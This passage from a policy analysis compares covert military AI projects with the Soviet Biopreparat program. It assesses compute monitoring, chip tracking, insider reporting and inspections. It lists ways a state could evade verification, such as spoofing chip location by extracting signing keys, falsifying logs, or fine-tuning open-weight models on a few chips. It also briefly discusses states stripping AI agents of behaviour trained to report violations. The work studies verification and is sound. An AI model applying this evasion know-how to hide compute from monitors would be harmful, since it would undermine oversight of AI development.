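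Anthropic sells its models openly, and many outsiders study them. If public estimates of compute were too high even for Anthropic's models, estimates for a secret military model would probably be worse. An analyst who overestimated the compute would also look for the wrong kind of site. A search limited to sites with 100,000 chips, for example, would miss the site of a model that needed 32,000.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that one group of Claude models took 3×10^26 operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the announcement, Nesov lowered the hardware figure to about 25,000 H100s and changed several assumptions about how Anthropic had used its chips. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most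 of the models, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks the effect on monitoring depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows with confidence.

Even an accurate compute figure would only partly show what a model can do. Developers train a model first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models had nearly identical scores for predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan therefore wants any limits on AI development to rest partly on tests of the finished models. He also wants independent evaluators to have access to the companies' internal processes, which a state running a covert project would not allow.

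### Comparison with Biopreparat

A large AI project is easier to find than Biopreparat's laboratories were, but evidence of its purpose may be even harder to obtain.

| | Soviet program | Covert AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | resembled vaccine and drug plants | distinctive cooling and power supply if large; nothing unusual if small |
| Key equipment | fermenters, sold to many industries | advanced chips, made by a few companies but in wide civilian use |
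| Civilian cover | real drug and veterinary production | real commercial computing, on the same machines |
| Change to military work | days or weeks for a mobilization plant | time to load new data and software |
| Stored product | reportedly hundreds of tons of agents | computer files |
| Accidents | at least 68 deaths at Sverdlovsk | usually no physical trace |
| Testing | animals and towers on an island | simulations, and outdoor trials of some weapons |

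The chip supply gives analysts an advantage they lacked in the Soviet case. They could compare a country's chip purchases with the capacity of its known data centers, much as UN inspectors did with Iraq's imports of growth medium. The method works best when civilian demand is small and stable, as it was in Iraq. But civilian demand for AI chips is very large and changes every few months, so a discrepancy of 32,000 chips could easily be a counting error or stock in a warehouse.

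A photograph of a data center would leave analysts as unsure of its purpose as they were about Vozrozhdeniye Island. Entering the building would help less than it did at Stepnogorsk, because military AI work needs nothing like the bomb-filling lines there. Visitors could count the chips and confirm they were running, but to learn more they would have to examine the data, software or finished model. Even these might be ambiguous, since a program that recognizes trucks in aerial photographs can serve a traffic agency or an artillery unit.

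A state may not need a large training run, because its army can download an open-weight model and use it without buying the chips needed to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that two widely available open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took roughly 4 to 5×10^24 operations to train.

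Adapting the model to a military task takes far less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training requires about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If an army trained a model with 100 billion weights on another billion tokens of military text, the training would take 6×10^20 operations, several thousand times fewer than the original training. Sixteen H100s could finish in about 26 hours, drawing some 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. No form of outside observation is likely to detect this. The adapted model might still be much weaker than the best secret ones, but most armies would find it easier to build and hide than anything Biopreparat made.

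### Monitoring chips and data centers

Researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's AI work under a future agreement. Most of these require the monitored state to admit inspectors or install equipment, so they are closer to the visits of the Trilateral process than to satellite photography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates two tasks: checking that declared data centers are doing what their owners say, and establishing that no large undeclared ones exist. A covert project could violate an agreement in either kind of data center.

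For the second task, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Its reasons are that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, secret sites may be hard to find, and the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could begin at once by counting chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

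In a later version, each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. The chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and at least some participation by the monitored countries. They think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but most of the methods they describe need years of research first.

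A chip register would also have to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of a world stock equal to 20 million H100s, the missing chips could carry out six training runs of 10^26 operations each at once. Monitors could reduce this problem by focusing on the newest chips, but older ones would remain useful as training methods improved.

Baker and colleagues propose three kinds of technology for checking declared data centers. Security features inside the chips could record the chips' activity. Devices attached to the network could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure electricity use, and monitors would use the readings to estimate the total amount of computation and check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. Each method is meant to protect the owner's models and data from theft, which should make states more willing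 to accept it.

Satellite images and open-source information have only a supporting role in this scheme. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence gathering as a separate method that a state might use without the other side's consent, but they say its effectiveness is unclear. States could probably get around their chip and sensor methods until researchers made substantial progress, and a government might not trust the supplier of the chips. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the 900-chip run would fall outside it.

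Scher and colleagues would go much further and ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips by tracing sales, measuring power consumption and inspecting sites at short notice.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense at current efficiency. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, however, the same chips could match the result of that run in about 50 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. They assume that the United States and China would lead the agreement together and persuade or pressure other countries to join. They believe the plan would be technically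 sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that new methods of AI development could weaken the plan.

A less intrusive proposal relies on the companies' own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest verifying a slowdown in AI development by having each company log all its computing work, including the chips, hours and purpose, and publish how much goes to making models more capable. They say the basic version is not robust enough, because companies would be under strong pressure to misreport, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing capacity, the error at a company with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s would be 36,000 H100s, enough to hide the run of 10^26 operations. The logs would also not cover a government data center unless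 the government agreed to keep logs there.

Monitoring military data centers would raise the same dispute over access that ended the Trilateral process, because their operators would want to protect intelligence and war plans as well as commercial secrets. Technology that checks a declared calculation without revealing its contents could be more acceptable than a visit by foreign experts with cameras and sampling kits. But both governments would have to trust the devices, and each would still have to tell the other where its military data centers were.

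## What insiders could add in the case of military AI

An insider could tell foreign governments the purpose of a military AI project, which satellite images and chip records rarely show. Someone who worked on the project might know who ordered it, what data the model was trained on and which military unit received it.

Insiders could also reveal a project that nobody suspected. If an army adapts a downloaded model on 16 chips, satellites have nothing unusual to photograph, but the people who did the work know about it. They may also know how a company's civilian and military teams are connected, for example that both use the same computers or one hands finished models to the other. Pasechnik revealed a similar connection when he identified scattered institutes as parts of one organization.

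An AI insider might bring better evidence than Pasechnik could. Biopreparat's security departments controlled its documents, so its defectors probably had to rely mainly on memory. A software engineer could copy training logs, orders and lists of users onto a small drive. Investigators could compare the dates in a training log with the data center's power use. If they later gained access to the data center, they could also check whether its computers held the same file. An unsupported file would deserve little more trust than an unsupported story, because digital documents are easy to forge.

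### Who would know

The number of possible informants depends on what the state is hiding. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about different violations of an AI agreement. For a secret data center, the list includes construction workers, guards, suppliers and finance staff as well as researchers and officials. Fewer people would know about secret work at a declared data center, mainly the researchers, the officials who ordered it and some of the staff who manage the computers. A state can therefore reduce the number of possible informants by using a building that already has a civilian purpose, as the Soviet government did.

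The research team alone can be large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out the Microsoft staff who supported its computers. All three are general-purpose models built from scratch, so a military team that adapted an existing model would probably be much smaller.

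### Secure reporting channels

Scher proposes secure channels, some of them anonymous, for reporting secret AI projects. A foreign government can open such a channel without the suspected state's consent, but that state can watch the people who might use it. Baker and colleagues point out that privacy tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating over the internet, do not protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has hacked. They suggest face-to-face meetings in a building that the monitors control, near the employer's offices. The meetings would work roughly like this:

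1. The two sides agree on which subjects the monitors may raise.
2. The employer regularly sends relevant employees to the building, whether or not they have anything to report.
3. Each employee reads the parts of the employer's declaration that concern his or her work, on a screen that nobody else can see.
4. The employee tells the monitors in private whether the declaration is accurate.
5. All visits last equally long, so that a long conversation does not give an informant away.

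Letting insiders read their employer's declaration partly overcomes compartmentation. An engineer who doesn't know that a project is military may still know that it used 4,000 chips in a month for which the employer declared 1,000. Insiders are less reliable on the purpose of the work. A Biopreparat employee who believed the closed legend would have honestly confirmed that the institute was working on defense.

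The monitored state has to consent to these meetings, and it could send the wrong people. Baker and colleagues would check the employees' identities against publications and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. An impostor might also reveal the deception. But the scheme could fail if the state divided the work so finely that only a few people understood it, and those people were willing to lie. A government could also refuse to send anyone from its military laboratories, much as Russia has kept foreign inspectors out of its own.

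In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class whistleblowing as a method that needs little or no access from the suspected state. This is true of receiving a report, but they also warn that a determined state could block its employees from contacting monitors. They suggest regular conversations with staff as a remedy, but the state would have to allow these conversations.

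### Asylum and rewards

Scher also suggests asylum guarantees that cover an informant's family. Only the country offering asylum has to agree, but the informant still has to get there. Pasechnik left his family behind, and Alibek went back to Russia for his. A government can make the offer much less attractive by never letting researchers travel with their families.

Money is another possible incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and Scher reports that it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. Exposing a secret military project would not produce a fine to share, so governments would need another source of money for rewards.

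Asylum and rewards can both encourage false reports. Curveball, for example, probably lied to get asylum. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms an allegation. This rule would be harder to apply to asylum, because an honest defector might wait years for confirmation and could not safely go home in the meantime.

### Protected interviews

Inspectors could also interview employees who don't want to reveal anything and look for contradictions in their answers. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and the suspected state would have to honor it.

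Proposals differ on whether the employee's government should be present at the interview. Scher suggests that it might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This could protect the employee from pressure by foreign inspectors, but few people would admit to a secret weapons project in front of an official from their own government. The private meetings that Baker and colleagues describe avoid this problem, but the monitored state would have to trust the inspectors not to recruit spies or collect trade secrets. The state could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had kept to the agreed subjects.

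Interviews fail if everyone involved can lie consistently. Scientists have not established that polygraphs, the current lie detectors, are reliable for screening staff. Scher would fund research into better lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the suspected state's consent. They could also follow money spent on hiring researchers or renting chips. Scher estimates that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI systems. An agency might notice if several dozen of them left their jobs for an employer nobody could identify.

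International inspectors already depend on this kind of help. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They suggest that in an agreement led by the United States and China, smaller countries could rely on each power to watch the other. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance.

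A state can guard against leaks by giving secret military AI work to a small group of carefully vetted people and keeping them under surveillance. Even when an intelligence agency finds something, it may be unable to publish the evidence without exposing its source, so other countries have to take its word. The American accusation that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program has this weakness.

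Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these methods would work. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three methods would be. These judgments are based on experience in other fields, since no AI agreement has yet tested the methods.

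### The chance of a report from a 300-person project

Suppose a secret project employs 300 people, about as many as the GPT-4 paper names, for five years. That is 1,500 person-years. The two Soviet defection rates give very different chances that at least one insider will come forward with enough knowledge to expose the project:

- **Rate based on all staff** (1 in 480,000 per year): 1 − e^(−1,500/480,000), or about 0.3%.
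- **Rate based on people with an overview** (1 in 1,600 per year): 1 − e^(−1,500/1,600), or about 61%.

The gap comes from different assumptions about how many of the 300 understand the project. The higher figure assumes that they all do. The lower one assumes the same proportion as in Biopreparat, where perhaps 100 of the 30,000 weapons staff had an overview, which would mean only one person in the new project.

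The next table gives the values between these extremes. Its last column uses a rate ten times higher, roughly the rate in the three years after Pasechnik left, when Soviet controls were weakening.

| People with an overview | Chance of a report in five years | Chance at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |
| 30 | 9% | 61% |
| 100 | 27% | 96% |
| 300 | 61% | over 99.9% |

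A government can therefore make a secret much safer by limiting how many people understand it and by keeping those people in the country. But these figures are not forecasts, because the Soviet rate is based on a single defection. Even if Biopreparat had 100 people with an overview, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% figure runs from about 2% to over 95%. Grimes's rate for the FBI laboratory, which comes from a freer country, would give about 31% instead of 61%.

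The probabilities in the table also affect how much analysts can infer from silence. Suppose they put the chance that a project exists at 20%, and no insider comes forward for five years. If a real project had a 61% chance of producing a report in that time, the silence lowers their estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 0.3%, the estimate stays at almost 20%. In 1965, the CIA inferred from a lack of evidence that Soviet activity was limited. That inference was sound only if a large program would probably have come to light.

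Even if a report is likely within five years, it may come too late. With 300 informed people, the chance of a report is 17% in the first year and less than 5% during a 90-day training run. A later report can still expose the project, but the state will already have the model.

### Differences from the Soviet case

AI researchers are probably harder to isolate than Soviet biologists were. Many have worked for several companies, attend international conferences and have former colleagues abroad. Some have also been willing to give up a lot to speak freely. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google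 DeepMind then signed an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. But they were criticizing private companies in democracies. An engineer on a secret military project could go to prison for speaking, and the state would probably staff the project with people it considered loyal.

A state can also restrict its AI staff much as the Soviet Union restricted its biologists. Scher suggests that, under an agreement, researchers in high-risk fields might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices, on computers that record what they do. Scher intends these measures to prevent secret research, but a government could also use them to prevent leaks, because they would make it much harder to copy files.

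Many military AI projects will also need only a few people. If five people spend a year adapting an open-weight model, the chance that one of them reports it is only 0.3%, even at the higher Soviet rate.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could shrink the teams further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once they can do that research alone, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain even then, such as leaders, data center staff and those who supervise the systems. But these people might not be useful informants, since a technician who replaces broken chips, for example, may know nothing about the software.

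AI agents might themselves report violations if their developers trained them to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring this. Scher and Thiergart discuss systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably achieve this in current systems, but that it may be extremely difficult in much more capable ones. A state could remove the behavior or never build it in. Baker and colleagues reply that this would take human engineers, who could then report what they had done.

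Pasechnik's testimony mattered partly because the Soviet Union had promised not to do the work he described. No general treaty bans military AI, so an AI insider might reveal a project that is secret but lawful. Other governments would want to know about it but could not call it a violation. An agreement would have to define the forbidden work clearly enough for employees to recognize it.

### Planted leaks

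Governments can also use false insiders. The FBI and the US Army deceived Moscow with a double agent for years, and fake AI documents would be easier to produce than a fake weapons program. A state could send a false informant to provoke an inspection of a rival's data center, hoping to learn military or commercial secrets. A state with a real secret project could direct inspectors to an innocent site to make them less likely to believe the next informant.

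Security services might also set up false reporting channels to catch people thinking of informing. Scher proposes similar stings for the opposite purpose, to catch researchers willing to join a forbidden project. Would-be informants who have heard of such traps may distrust real channels too. Regular meetings in a building run by the monitors reduce this risk, because employees know whom they are talking to.

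### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from being fired or punished by their employers. The main proposal in the U.S. Congress to protect AI staff is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which has sponsors from both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. According to Legisletter's June 2026 summary, *S. 1792*, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Those who suffer retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

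According to a statement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill would protect people who report not only lawbreaking but also a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this broader coverage the bill's most important feature because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. Most existing federal protections for private employees apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

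In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on that bill in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The amendment's outcome had therefore not yet been decided, and AI employees probably still have no federal protection written specifically for them.

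California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026. It protects certain employees of large AI developers who report safety dangers, but only if the danger threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticize as too high. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it offers little protection to someone worried about an authorized military project.

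In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Legal protection for people who use it was due to begin in August 2026. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower rules leave national secrecy laws in place.

None of these measures would let someone reveal classified military work to a foreign government or an international monitor. In the United States, people with access to secrets can take some complaints to inspectors general or to committees of Congress, but giving classified defense information to another state is a crime. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists problems that employees should report, including security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. An engineer who took a secret model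 abroad as evidence would be causing such a failure.

These laws also do little for citizens of a rival state. An American court cannot make a Chinese military laboratory rehire an engineer, and an EU official who receives an anonymous report from abroad cannot protect the sender from arrest. Such insiders need asylum, or an international agreement that obliges their own government not to punish them.

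### Insiders and other methods compared

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Evidence of purpose | False alarms | Consent of the suspected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | unpredictable; possibly decades | projects of any size, if someone who knows comes forward | potentially strong, especially with documents | lies, hearsay, planted stories | none for defectors; essential for interviews |
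| Remote observation | months, during construction | large sites; misses small or well-hidden ones | weak | ordinary data centers | none |
| Supply records | weeks to months after a sale | new advanced chips; misses old, smuggled or homemade ones | weak | stockpiles, resale, counting errors | none for foreign sellers' records; needed for the state's own |
| On-site inspection | days under an existing agreement; otherwise years | only the sites visited | moderate; stronger with access to data and software | ambiguous files and equipment | almost always |

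Each method has known ways around it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data center underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or disguise its electricity use by placing the center inside a power plant. To avoid leaving supply records, it could make its own chips, use older ones or buy through shell companies. At a declared site, it could falsify the computer logs or move the work to an organization that inspectors do not know is developing AI.

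Insiders are valuable partly because most of these ways of hiding work require more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which would be hard to find by satellite. Few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report the project. Someone who secretly altered a chip's design to defeat monitoring would also normally need approval from several people at the manufacturer. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner than monitoring devices that engineers have yet to develop.

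The main argument against relying on insiders is that nobody can plan for them. Britain had suspected a Soviet program for years before Pasechnik defected, and could not have made him come sooner. Insiders are also least likely to emerge from projects with few chips, which other methods are worst at detecting, because those projects usually have few staff. A state that knew its rivals depended on informants could keep its teams small, but secrecy alone would not reduce the number of chips it needed for a large training run.

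### Using a tip to direct an inspection

A tip can be useful without proving a violation. Suppose 1,000 data centers could contain a secret project and inspectors can visit 18 a year, the number that New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side. If they choose sites at random, they have a 1.8% chance of visiting the right one that year. If an informant names a site and such tips are right three times in ten, a single visit there has a 30% chance of being to the right one. A false tip would waste one of the 18 visits, which is much less harmful than a government making a false accusation.

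The informant could also tell inspectors what to look for. Besides counting chips, inspectors could then ask for a particular training log, interview a named team or check who had used certain machines on certain dates. Pasechnik's testimony gave the British and American team this advantage in 1991.

Baker and colleagues describe how monitors could respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. They would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or group more closely. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch off some of its data centers during the investigation. This would let monitors act on a weak tip without treating it as proof.

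The suspected state would still have to let the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand short-notice inspections that the other side may not refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used it. An AI agreement could have the same problem if every inspection amounted to a public accusation. Routine visits would make it easier to follow up a tip without revealing that there was one.

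Speed would matter more than it did with Biopreparat. About 15 months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visits, and his former colleagues used the time to clean the laboratories. The dented steel chamber was still there when the inspectors arrived, but an AI team could delete the files that would serve as evidence in minutes. Inspectors would have a better chance if the monitors already held copies of the data center's activity logs, or if the informant had stayed in the job and the state did not know about the leak.

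An inspection could put such an informant in danger. If inspectors went straight to the right room and asked for the right file, security officers would look for whoever had told them. Inspectors could hide their reason for coming by visiting several sites and asking for many files at each, but this would use up visits and give the state more time to delete the evidence.
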